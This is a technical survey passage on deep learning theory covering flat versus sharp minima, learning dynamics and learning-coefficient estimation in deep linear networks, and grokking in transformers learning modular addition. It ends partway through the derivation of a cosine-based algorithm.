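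A more curved target function leads to more curvature over the weights in some models but not in others. If the target is ax², with curvature 2a, and the model is wx², half the mean squared error is (q/2)(w − a)², where q is the average of x⁴ over the data. The curvature over w is q whatever the value of a, so a target that is 100 times as curved gives an equally flat minimum. If the model instead has two weights in sequence and predicts w₁w₂x², the sharpness at a perfect fit is q(w₁² + w₂²), which is at least 2aq, so a more curved target requires a sharper minimum. However, increasing a also makes the target's values larger, which could equally be the cause.

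For some networks, theorems show that a very flat minimum of the loss cannot produce a fitted function that bends a great deal. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (2024) covers networks with one input, one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. It proves that low sharpness over the weights limits a weighted total of the fitted function's second derivative over the range of the data. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar analysis for networks with many inputs and tests its bound on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. These results concern how much the function bends across all the data, which its curvature at one of its own low points does not determine.

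Mason-Williams and colleagues looked for the link by training small networks on seven test functions. Each training set had 10,000 points with both coordinates between −3.5 and 3.5, a range that excludes two of Himmelblau's four minima. They measured sharpness as the average change in loss when they perturbed the weights slightly. At a training loss of 300, sharpness was 20–50 for the Rosenbrock and Beale functions, 5–10 for Rastrigin, Booth and Himmelblau, and lowest for the three-hump camel and the Sphere, x² + y².

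This order does not follow the curvature over the inputs. Rastrigin's function has a trace of 794 at its lowest point and Beale's only 49, yet the Rastrigin networks were flatter, probably because they had not learned the ripples that produce the curvature. On this square, a network that always outputs 28 has a mean squared error of about 129 on Rastrigin's function, and one that always outputs zero has an error of about 93 on the Sphere, both well below 300. The comparisons at losses of 10 and 1 leave out Rastrigin's function.

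The targets also differ in scale, with a highest value on the square of 24.5 for the Sphere and about 24,800 for Rosenbrock. The experiment shows that the same architecture can have different sharpness at the same loss when it learns different targets, but it does not separate the effect of a target's shape from the effect of its scale.

### Circles with a shrinking gap

The second stage is a classification task whose difficulty the researchers can change while test accuracy stays perfect. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a small network to separate 100 points arranged in two concentric circles. They first repeated an earlier experiment with random labels. The networks fitted every training point by drawing ragged boundaries, did worse on test points, and ended at much sharper minima by both the Fisher–Rao norm and Relative Flatness. On its own, this result suggests that sharpness is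 a sign of memorisation.

The researchers then kept the labels correct and enlarged the inner circle step by step, from a single point to nine tenths of the outer radius. They trained 100 networks at each step. All of them classified every training and test point correctly, but both measures rose as the gap narrowed.

A short calculation suggests why. If the network outputs −m on one circle and m on the other, its output changes by 2m across the gap. With an outer radius of 1, the average slope across the gap is 4m when the inner radius is 0.5 and 20m when it is 0.9. The network may produce the steeper slope with larger weights, or it may end up with a smaller m and therefore a higher loss. Either could raise the measured sharpness. The experiment does not distinguish the two, because every network trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data) rather than to a fixed loss.

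The circles are a counterexample to the claim that a sharp minimum always means memorisation. They do not rule out the narrower claim that the flatter of two minima on the *same* loss landscape generalises better, because each gap is a different dataset with its own landscape. Relative Flatness was orders of magnitude higher with random labels than with narrow gaps, so a very high value might still be a sign of memorisation.

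### Image classifiers

Mason-Williams and colleagues warn that synthetic results are not guaranteed to transfer across scales when the loss landscape is highly non-convex. They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs under six conditions. One was a baseline, and the others added SAM, weight decay or augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images. Each condition used the same ten sets of starting weights and the same data order.

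The table gives the averages. Training accuracy is the sum of the reported test accuracy and generalisation gap.

| Condition | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 100% | 0.032 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.065 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.107 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 100% | 0.127 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 3.940 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 5.571 |

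The baseline was the flattest and the least accurate. With augmentation and SAM, test accuracy rose by almost 19 points, while the Fisher–Rao norm rose about 170-fold and Relative Flatness about 140-fold. Accuracy on corrupted images also improved, from 58.6% to 71.4%. But greater sharpness did not always come with a benefit, as weight decay doubled the Fisher–Rao norm without significantly improving test accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues found the same overall pattern in two other architectures. They interpret it as a sign that regularisation, the general name for techniques such as augmentation, SAM and weight decay, leads networks to more complex functions with tighter boundaries between classes.

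### Sharpness and unfinished training

The results in the table have another possible explanation. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, penalises low probability on the correct class. For two classes it is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct class's score minus the other's. Its second derivative is about e⁻ᵐ when m is large. If a single weight w sets this difference, so that m = w, then raising w from 2 to 10 changes no decision but lowers the curvature from 0.105 to 0.000045. The product of the weight and the loss's derivative with respect to it, which is used to calculate the Fisher–Rao norm, falls in size from 0.238 to 0.00045. A network that has almost eliminated its training loss therefore looks flat even if it generalises badly. Augmentation makes that loss harder to eliminate in 100 epochs, so it could raise both accuracy and sharpness without either causing the other.

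Granziol derived this effect for deeper networks and demonstrated it on logistic regression, where the loss is convex and there is no doubt about which minimum training has found. Stronger weight decay raised validation accuracy on MNIST from 93.48% to 94.08% and the Hessian's largest eigenvalue from 12.3 to 15.8. Weight decay keeps the weights small, which keeps the loss from approaching zero. The effect depends on the loss function. According to *Flatland* (2026), the lower bound on sharpness in one part of the Hessian is zero under cross-entropy but positive under squared error. Relative Flatness has the same weakness as the plain Hessian, because one factor in Opazo's expression for it under softmax vanishes as the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1.

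Mason-Williams and colleagues' additional runs make a test possible. They added SAM to augmentation at four combinations of batch size and learning rate. In this table, each arrow runs from augmentation alone to augmentation with SAM:

| Batch size, learning rate | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256, 0.001 | 88.6% → 90.8% | 99.0% → 97.7% | 3.94 → 5.57 |
| 128, 0.001 | 90.5% → 92.1% | 99.6% → 99.0% | 2.47 → 4.07 |
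| 256, 0.01 | 92.1% → 93.1% | 99.7% → 100% | 2.39 → 1.17 |
| 128, 0.01 | 92.3% → 93.3% | 99.8% → 100% | 2.09 → 1.01 |

SAM improved test accuracy in all four cases. The Fisher–Rao norm and Relative Flatness both rose in the two cases where training accuracy fell, and both fell in the two where training accuracy rose. In these cases, sharpness followed how completely the network had fitted its training data rather than how well it generalised.

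Varying SAM's radius ρ without augmentation gives a similar result. Raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.5 increases the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.107 to 14.8 and reduces the share of training images the network fits from 100% to about 64%. Test accuracy peaks between these radii, at 83.5% for ρ = 0.25. The smallest radius, 0.0025, gives a model that is flatter and slightly more accurate than the baseline.

Two observations are harder to explain this way. First, SAM alone, at ρ = 0.05, more than tripled the Fisher–Rao norm while training accuracy stayed at about 100%. But the losses of two networks with perfect accuracy can still differ many times over, so a difference in loss could still explain this result. Second, ResNet-18 models trained on partly or wholly random labels all ended with a training loss of about 0.0001. Relative Flatness rose from 33.7 with no random labels to 47.1 with all random labels,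 while the training loss rose by only 9%. What the network has learned therefore seems to affect sharpness even at nearly equal loss, though only by a factor of 1.4.

In the same experiment, the Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.031 to 283, but for a different reason. The researchers measured sharpness on the original labels, while the networks trained on random labels had learned to predict different ones. These networks therefore had a high loss on the original labels and were not at a minimum of that loss. Relative Flatness avoids this problem because, for softmax, it depends on the predicted probabilities and not on the labels.

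Unfinished training also weakens evidence in favour of flat minima. Across the same four combinations of settings, the baseline's test accuracy rose from 72.0% to 76.7%, 83.8% and 85.0%, while Relative Flatness (lower is flatter) fell from 34.6 to 27.9, 16.6 and 8.8. Among these unregularised networks, the flatter ones generalised better, the reverse of the trend across regularisers. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe such a reversal as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. But higher learning rates and smaller batches can also lower the training loss further in the same number of epochs, which would reduce the measured sharpness too.

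### Flat minima that do not generalise

A minimum can be as flat as possible and still fail to generalise, but whether this happens depends on small details of the architecture. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) shows this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each input is a string of d values, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. Wen, Li and Ma measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and consider only networks that fit the training data perfectly.

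If the hidden units have no bias (an added constant), all the flattest solutions generalise once the number of training examples is somewhat larger than d. With a bias, some of the flattest solutions generalise and others fail on every input outside the training set.

The memorising solution has one hidden unit for each training example. The bias lets each unit respond only to its own example, so the network outputs zero for any new input. The solution that generalises has four active units, one for each combination of signs of the first two values. For squared error and a perfect fit, the trace of the Hessian is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. Both networks attain its lowest possible value here, 4√(d + 1), or about 22.3 for d = 30. With 100 training examples out of about a billion possible inputs, the memorising network is wrong on almost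 every input, while the generalising network is always right. The memorising solution fails without a bias, because a unit that outputs zero on an input x must respond to −x, unless its weighted sum is exactly zero for both.

Wen and colleagues then ran SAM with d = 30 and 100 examples. Without a bias, SAM found a network that generalised perfectly. With a bias, it found a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse. In a third design, which rescales the hidden layer's outputs to a fixed length, some of the flattest solutions again generalise and others don't, yet SAM generalised almost perfectly. The existence of both kinds is proved, but which kind SAM finds is an experimental result. Something other than low sharpness must account for SAM's success here, since the solutions that fail to generalise are just as flat.

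These networks used squared error. In December 2025, Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, gave a more extreme counterexample for logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. They place n training points evenly between −1 and 1, give them any labels at all, and construct a network whose output is γ or −γ at each point, to match its label. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most a constant times

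(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

For n = 10, this expression is about 0.045 at γ = 10 and 0.000004 at γ = 20. A network can therefore memorise pure noise at an arbitrarily flat point, if its predictions are confident enough. This happens because of the same exponential that makes well-fitted image classifiers look flat. It cannot happen under squared error in the one-input networks of *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, where every perfect fit to noisy labels is sharp.

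Qiao and Wang also show that part of the hypothesis holds. They prove that a network with weights of limited size cannot overfit badly. Under a mild further assumption about what gradient descent finds, they prove that flat solutions are close to optimal in the region between the leftmost and rightmost inputs where the predictions are uncertain. They do not prove that gradient descent reaches either the good solutions or the pathological ones.

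### What a counterexample leaves to be measured

Rescaling and the circles show that sharp minima don't have to generalise badly. A theorem that the flattest minima must generalise well would need to restrict the architecture, the data or the loss, because the memorising networks are counterexamples. A tendency for flatter minima to generalise better could still help someone choose between two models, even if it had exceptions.

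How useful it is depends partly on which minima training reaches. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) gives an exact answer for one model whose perfect fits include arbitrarily sharp ones. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) selects a single value of sharpness, and whether that is flatter or sharper than the result of plain gradient descent depends on how unevenly the label noise is spread across the outputs. A November 2026 review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, interprets the wider evidence as support for a preference for flat minima, since SGD tends to find flatter solutions than full-batch training at the same learning rate, but acknowledges that uneven label noise can reverse this preference. A preference for flat minima would not show that flatness makes the solutions generalise.

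An intervention on sharpness alone could show that, but it is difficult to carry out. Han and colleagues tried it in 2025 on networks that generalise only long after they have fitted their training data. When they kept Relative Flatness from improving, the networks had trouble leaving the memorisation phase. But they used the upper bound that is easier to compute, and Opazo shows that a penalty based on this bound can push two networks with identical predictions towards different functions, so the effect may not come from flatness. In Opazo's own long CIFAR-10 runs, such penalties suppressed generalisation substantially and reversibly, but the evidence that they specifically delayed it after memorisation was less consistent.

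The most informative measurement missing for the image classifiers is a comparison of regularised and unregularised networks at equal training loss. Mason-Williams and colleagues matched the loss for their test functions, but trained every image classifier for the same number of epochs. They too regard the causal relationship between the training method, the learned function and sharpness as unresolved.

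## Deep linear networks: exact learning curves and a complexity measure checked against them

Without its ReLU, the two-weight network of the previous section predicts w₁w₂x. This is the smallest deep linear network, a network whose layers multiply their inputs by weights and do nothing else. With k layers, the prediction is

f(x) = Wₖ ⋯ W₂W₁x,

where each W is a matrix of weights. Multiplying the matrices together leaves a single matrix, so extra layers do not let the network compute anything new. The prediction is linear in the inputs, because doubling x doubles it. It is not linear in the weights, because doubling both w₁ and w₂ quadruples w₁w₂x. (A later section covers the opposite simplification, networks that are linear in their weights but not in their inputs.) The loss landscape therefore has plateaus and connected sets of minima, as in other deep networks, although the function is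 as simple as in linear regression. Under certain assumptions, researchers can calculate the whole course of training. They can also calculate how complex a solution is, in a sense explained below, and use that value to check a method that estimates complexity in other networks.

### The learning curve of one mode

Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into modes. Each mode links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs, and its strength s is called a singular value. For example, the rule that turns (x₁, x₂) into (4x₁, x₂) has one mode of strength 4 and one of strength 1.

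Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how a linear network with two layers of weights learns such a rule. Suppose that each mode has its own weight a in the first layer and b in the second, so that the network's current strength in that mode is u = ab. If the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated, with a variance of 1), the mode adds ½(s − ab)² to the loss. Gradient flow (gradient descent with very small steps) then gives

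da/dt = b(s − ab),  db/dt = a(s − ab).

Both a² and b² change at the rate 2ab(s − ab), so their difference stays constant, and weights that start equal remain equal. In that case a² = b² = u, and the product rule gives

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − ab) = 2u(s − u).

From a starting value u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)].

The curve is S-shaped: growth is slow at first because it is proportional to u, then speeds up, and levels off as u approaches s. The curve reaches half its final height at t = ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). With u₀ = 0.001, this happens at t = 1.04 for s = 4 and t = 3.45 for s = 1. The strong mode reaches 90% of its final strength at t = 1.31, or about 131 steps of size 0.01, when the weak mode is at only 1.4%. The total loss falls from 8.5 to about 0.5, stays there for a while, and then falls to zero.

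Learning follows this order because the network multiplies its weights. A single layer would have one weight u per mode and follow du/dt = s − u, so a mode starting near zero would reach half height at t = 0.69 whatever its strength. The order also depends on small initial weights. If both modes start at u = 0.5, the weak one is already at half height, and the strong one gets there only at t = 0.24.

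Each plateau lies near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. At a = b = 0, the curvature is −s along the direction in which a and b grow together, so the loss falls more steeply in that direction for stronger modes.

The exact curves depend on whitened inputs, a = b, very small steps, and initial weights already aligned with the modes. Without this alignment, the modes generally influence one another, so the equations no longer separate. The ordering is more robust. Simon and colleagues cite results showing that smaller initial weights, more layers, more noise from small batches and stronger weight decay strengthen the tendency to learn some components of a task before others.

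### The order of learning in nonlinear networks

Saxe and colleagues compared their curves with those of a network of nonlinear tanh units, and cautioned that any similarity probably depends on the problem. Proofs for nonlinear networks are still limited. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of stage-by-stage learning for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular training data. It describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

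Experiments show similar sequences in larger models. *Position* (2026), which argues that a science of AI has to study training, summarises several of these experiments. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent first use differences between the classes' average inputs, then correlations between input values, and only later more complicated statistics. Early in training, language models develop a part that predicts the next token from the current token alone. In *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a two-layer transformer trained on natural language learned to distinguish broad categories such as animals and plants before finer ones. The paper explains this by showing that, in a simplified model with squared error, concepts with larger singular values are learned first.

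*Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) solves a simplified transformer in which a mode's learning time is proportional to 1/s², rather than roughly 1/s as in Saxe and colleagues' formula. The paper then looks for the same staggered learning in nonlinear transformers, using the effective rank of the weight matrices, which measures how evenly their size is spread over the modes. The effective rank should fall while the dominant modes grow and recover as the others catch up, and the measurements followed that pattern.

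The linear theory predicts that networks learn strong patterns first, where the strength s comes from the correlation between inputs and outputs in the data. It does not predict that they learn simple patterns first. *Position* raises the same issue for real networks, which may just learn whatever occurs most often, while natural data happen to contain many patterns that simple statistics describe.

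An experiment by Shah and colleagues (2020), described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), partly separates these explanations. Each input joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Every network relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph had no effect. Since both halves predicted the label equally often, frequency alone cannot explain the preference. However, two handwritten zeros probably resemble each other more than two photographs of cars do, so the digit may also have had the stronger linear correlation with the label. The linear network eventually learns its weak mode, whereas these networks never used the photograph.

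The optimiser matters as well. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that networks learned simpler mappings faster in most of the combinations it tested, but the order reversed for a ResNet trained on images with Adam. In *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) found that Muon also departs from the sequence when it uses the whole training set at every step.

The two-mode example shows why. An idealised Muon replaces the gradient matrix with one whose modes all have strength 1, so a and b grow at the same constant speed in every mode. Starting near zero, they reach their target after a time of about √s, which is 2 for s = 4 and 1 for s = 1. Both modes rise together, and the weak one finishes first. Jacobs and Burkholz show that noise from small batches restores the usual order. When the gradient is small compared with the noise, Muon's average update becomes roughly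 proportional to the gradient, as in gradient descent. They derive this for deep linear models, so it may not explain Muon's success in training language models.

### Complexity as a rate of shrinking volume

The measure of complexity that researchers check on deep linear networks is the learning coefficient. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

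V(ε) ≈ cε^λ(−ln ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. A low λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so good settings of the weights are relatively plentiful. When m = 1, halving a small tolerance takes λ extra bits of information about the weights.

For the bowl w₁² + w₂², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. In any model with d weights and an ordinary quadratic minimum, λ is d/2.

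The loss w₁²w₂² is that of the linear network w₁w₂x when the correct output is always zero. It vanishes on both axes, which form a cross. Within the square from −1 to 1, the area where the loss is below ε is

4√ε[1 + ½ln(1/ε)],

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the disc 100 times smaller, from 0.031 to 0.00031, but the area around the cross only about 6 times smaller, from 1.32 to 0.22.

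Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the measure to trained networks by counting only weights in a small ball around one minimum, which also avoids the infinite volumes of the previous section. They proved that a smooth, reversible change of variables leaves λ unchanged, because it can multiply volumes only by a bounded factor, which affects c but not the exponent. For the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² from that section, λ is 1/2 at every minimum, however sharp.

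Watanabe proved that λ affects which solutions Bayesian learning prefers. With n training examples, the probability that Bayesian learning gives to the region around a minimum depends mainly on

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the training loss at the minimum, and a lower total means a higher probability. Suppose that one minimum has a coefficient 10 lower than another. With 1,000 examples, Bayesian learning still prefers it if its loss is up to 0.069 higher. With a million examples, the allowance is only 0.00014. Lau and colleagues suspect that something similar holds for stochastic gradient descent, but the theorem covers only Bayesian learning.

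A low coefficient also need not mean a simple function. The researcher Joar Skalse had objected in 2023 that a preference for low coefficients cannot by itself explain why networks favour simple functions. Lau and colleagues agree, and illustrate the point with a model that has one weight between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x).

Here f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 1, the error in reproducing f₁ is proportional to 1 − w, so the squared loss gives λ = 1/2. Near w = 0, the error in reproducing f₂ is proportional to w⁸, which gives λ = 1/16. By this measure, the lookup table is less complex. The coefficient describes how hard it is for a particular model to represent a function precisely. Lau and colleagues consider it an open question whether this agrees with other notions of simplicity in realistic networks.

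### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly when a network has millions of weights. The estimator that Lau and colleagues use perturbs the trained weights at random and records how much the loss rises:

1. Start at the trained weights w* and record their training loss, L(w*).
2. Draw a small batch of data, compute the gradient g of its average loss at the current weights w, and change the weights by (δ/2)[γ(w* − w) − nβg] plus Gaussian noise. Here δ is the step size and also the variance of the noise, γ sets the strength of the pull back to w*, n is the number of training examples, and β = 1/ln n.
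3. Repeat this thousands of times, and discard the early steps, during which the loss is still rising.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps and compute λ̂ = nβ[average loss − L(w*)].

The random steps are called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). They are meant to sample weights with probability proportional to exp[−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²], which favours weights that have low loss and are close to w*.

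The method works because curvature cancels out. In a direction where the loss rises as hw²/2, a larger h makes the loss steeper but also keeps the samples closer to the minimum, so the direction adds ½ to the estimate for any h (ignoring the pull towards w*). With d such directions the total is d/2, which is correct. If the loss rises as w¹⁶, as it does near the lookup table above, the direction adds 1/16, which is also correct.

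The pull γ complicates this. A direction of curvature h then adds

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ).

For 50,000 training examples, nβ is about 4,600. With γ = 1, a direction of curvature 0.1 adds 0.499 to the estimate, but one of curvature 0.00005 adds only about 0.09, so a nearly flat direction counts much like an exactly flat one. A smaller γ would reduce this error but let the samples move farther from w*. They may then reach a region with lower loss than w*, which can make the estimate negative.

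If the step size is too small, the samples do not spread far enough in the available time and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or make the calculation fail. Lau and colleagues recommend choosing the step size using a diagnostic from older sampling methods, and running the sampler until the loss stops rising.

### A check with up to 100 million parameters

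To test the estimator, researchers need networks whose learning coefficient they know. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the coefficient of linear networks of any depth. The coefficient depends on the width of each layer and the rank of the target matrix, which is the number of modes with nonzero strength.

Suppose the target has rank 2, with 10 inputs and 10 outputs, and every layer of the network has width 10. A network with one layer of weights has 100 weights, and λ is half that number, 50, as for any quadratic minimum. With two layers, the network has 200 weights, but Aoyagi's formula gives a λ of 42. With three, it has 300 weights and λ is 39.5. λ falls as the number of weights rises because a deeper network has more ways to change its weights without changing its function. Lau and colleagues found the same trend in the theoretical values for randomly generated linear networks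 with up to 800 hidden layers.

They then compared estimates with theory on 545 random linear networks, with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely across this range. They were also accurate when estimation started from weights found by training, not only from weights constructed to fit perfectly. Furman and Lau explain in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) that this test was needed because the estimator had previously been checked against true values only in models with two weights.

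Furman and Lau also tested a small ReLU network, with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 20 units. No theoretical value exists for it, so they compared SGLD with a slower method that uses the whole dataset for every step, and the two agreed almost exactly. The estimate also stayed the same when they rescaled two adjacent layers of a ReLU network by factors covering eight orders of magnitude. For that test, they had to adjust the sampler's step sizes by hand to match the rescaling, which requires knowing how the weights were rescaled.

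Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the perfect solutions, but the estimator measures the coefficient at one of them, so the two values may differ. Lau and colleagues expected them to be close but did not know whether they were.

### Which sampler comes closest

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, closed this gap by constructing two types of solution whose own coefficients they could calculate. "Special" solutions lie where many pieces of the set of perfect solutions meet, like the centre of the cross w₁w₂ = 0. They have the lowest possible coefficient, so Aoyagi's formula applies to them. "Generic" solutions can lie anywhere on the set and usually have more directions in which the loss rises.

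For a generic solution, the coefficient depends on the ranks of all the partial products of its matrices, such as W₃W₂. Hitchcock and Hoogland have to find every maximal pattern of ranks that fits the target and is at least as large as the solution's own pattern. They find these one by one, by solving a sequence of integer optimisation problems. The number of patterns grows so quickly with depth and width that the generic tests stop at about 10,000 parameters, with no more than five layers of width 50, while the special tests reach 100 million parameters.

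They compared SGLD with four other samplers. RMSPropSGLD, which adapts the step size for each weight much as Adam does, worked best for special solutions in large networks. It gave accurate estimates over a wide range of step sizes. AdamSGLD was about as accurate but harder to tune, because it deteriorated gradually when the step size was too large, whereas RMSPropSGLD failed conspicuously. With plain SGLD on 10-million-parameter networks, the step sizes that gave a small average error also made many runs diverge.

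The ranking changed in small networks, where SGHMC and SGNHT, two samplers that use momentum, performed best across both types of solution. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD systematically overestimated the coefficient at generic solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. SGLD was accurate at generic solutions but underestimated the coefficient at special ones. Nobody can yet check whether the same errors occur at generic solutions in large networks.

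These differences matter for researchers who follow the coefficient during training. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that many applications need only to know which of two values is larger, and RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD also preserved that order best in the larger networks. But this test used special solutions. If training moves a network from one type of solution to the other, a change in the sampler's error could account for part of the measured change.

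Existing theory also does not explain why these samplers work. Proofs that SGLD visits weights with the right probabilities assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance from some point. The loss of a linear network with k layers is a polynomial of degree 2k, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when the network has two or more layers.

### Networks with no known coefficient

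Lau and colleagues also applied the estimator to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Lau and colleagues recommend using the estimates only to compare similar networks, because the true values are unknown. Even these comparisons are open to doubt, as comparisons of sharpness are, because a network that fits its training data more completely can have lower curvature. As the calculation with γ shows, the estimator may then count more directions as flat and give a lower value.

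For a transformer, the experimenter has to choose the settings without a known true value to check them against. Lau and colleagues did ten training runs of a language model with two attention layers and 3.4 million parameters. The estimates were similar across the training runs and were a small fraction of the number of parameters. But they used γ = 100 and 20 sampler runs of 200 samples each, whereas for linear networks they had used γ = 1 and at least 10,000 steps. The agreement with Aoyagi's formula therefore does not validate the settings used for the transformer.

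Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the coefficient of individual attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, in a four-layer language model. They had no true values to compare against, so they judged the samplers by consistency. RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves over training at different step sizes, while SGLD was less stable and could return a plausible but inaccurate value without warning. Consistency is useful but does not establish accuracy, since RMSPropSGLD's estimates at generic solutions in small linear networks varied little and were still too high.

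Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of flatness that a loss can have. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the coefficient of a linear network is always half the local codimension, which is the number of independent directions leading away from the set of perfect solutions. In general, half the codimension is only an upper limit. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero on the same cross as w₁²w₂², with a codimension of 1, but its coefficient at the centre is 1/4, not 1/2. Transformers may well have this kind of flatness, but linear networks cannot be used to test whether a sampler handles it.

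Researchers nevertheless use the estimates to study language models. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite work on models of up to 100 million parameters, in which changes in the coefficient during training coincided with changes in behaviour. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version of the measure that researchers have used to track how attention heads specialise. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) estimates the coefficient in transformers to study how it relates to compressibility. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) connects this section's two subjects by applying singular value decomposition to token sequences in real text. Many of the resulting modes involve closing brackets, newlines and other punctuation.

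*Patterning* (2026) treats the coefficient as a target as well as measuring it, to influence which of several solutions with equal loss a model learns. The method's theoretical basis is the Bayesian preference for low coefficients, so experiments have to show whether it works with ordinary training.

Recent mathematical work may provide better checks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) criticises sampling because it has no convergence guarantees and takes a lot of work to tune when no true value is available. The paper's exact method is for models with two parameters. For three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients* reports that an earlier formula can be far from known values. That formula holds only at well-behaved points, and the paper derives upper bounds for the rest. Such a bound could show that an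 estimate is too high, as RMSPropSGLD's are at generic solutions, but not that an estimate is too low.

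## Modular addition: a learned algorithm that can be written down

A learning coefficient summarises a trained network in one number, but for modular addition, researchers have written out the calculation that a small trained transformer appears to perform. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1, and subtract p if the total is p or more. With p = 12 this is arithmetic on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Researchers usually choose a prime p, often 113. There are then 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums, and a network trained on some of them can be tested on the rest.

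### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 weights on tables of this kind. In their best-known run, they trained it on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues called this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". According to Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

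The network receives each number as a separate symbol with no numerical meaning, so it has to learn the structure of the table. For the network, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as adding modulo 96, because renaming the symbols turns one table into the other.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On a table for combining permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median wait by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait about six times as long. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose together.

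With weight decay, networks needed less than half as much data as with most other changes that Power and colleagues tried. Their best-known run used no weight decay and still grokked, but the networks in the next experiment did not grok without some form of regularisation.

### A sum of cosines

One way to solve the task is to place the numbers on a circle, with n at the angle 2πkn/p. The whole number k, called the frequency, is how many times the sequence from 0 to p − 1 winds round the circle. Adding the angles of a and b gives the angle of a + b, and the subtraction of p happens by itself, because a full turn changes nothing. Each possible answer c then gets the score

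cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other one.

For p = 7 the scores depend only on how far c is from the right answer:

| Distance from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the next-best answers. Adding frequency 2 raises this margin to 1.60, because the two waves both peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. With frequency 3 as well, every wrong answer scores −0.5 and the margin is 3.5.

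Combining frequencies matters more when p is large. For p = 113, any single frequency gives a lead of only 0.0015, which a little noise could eliminate. Combining the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 with equal weights gives a lead of 2.41.

A network can compute these scores in stages. With w = 2πk/p, two standard identities combine the inputs:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

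sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

A third identity gives the score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

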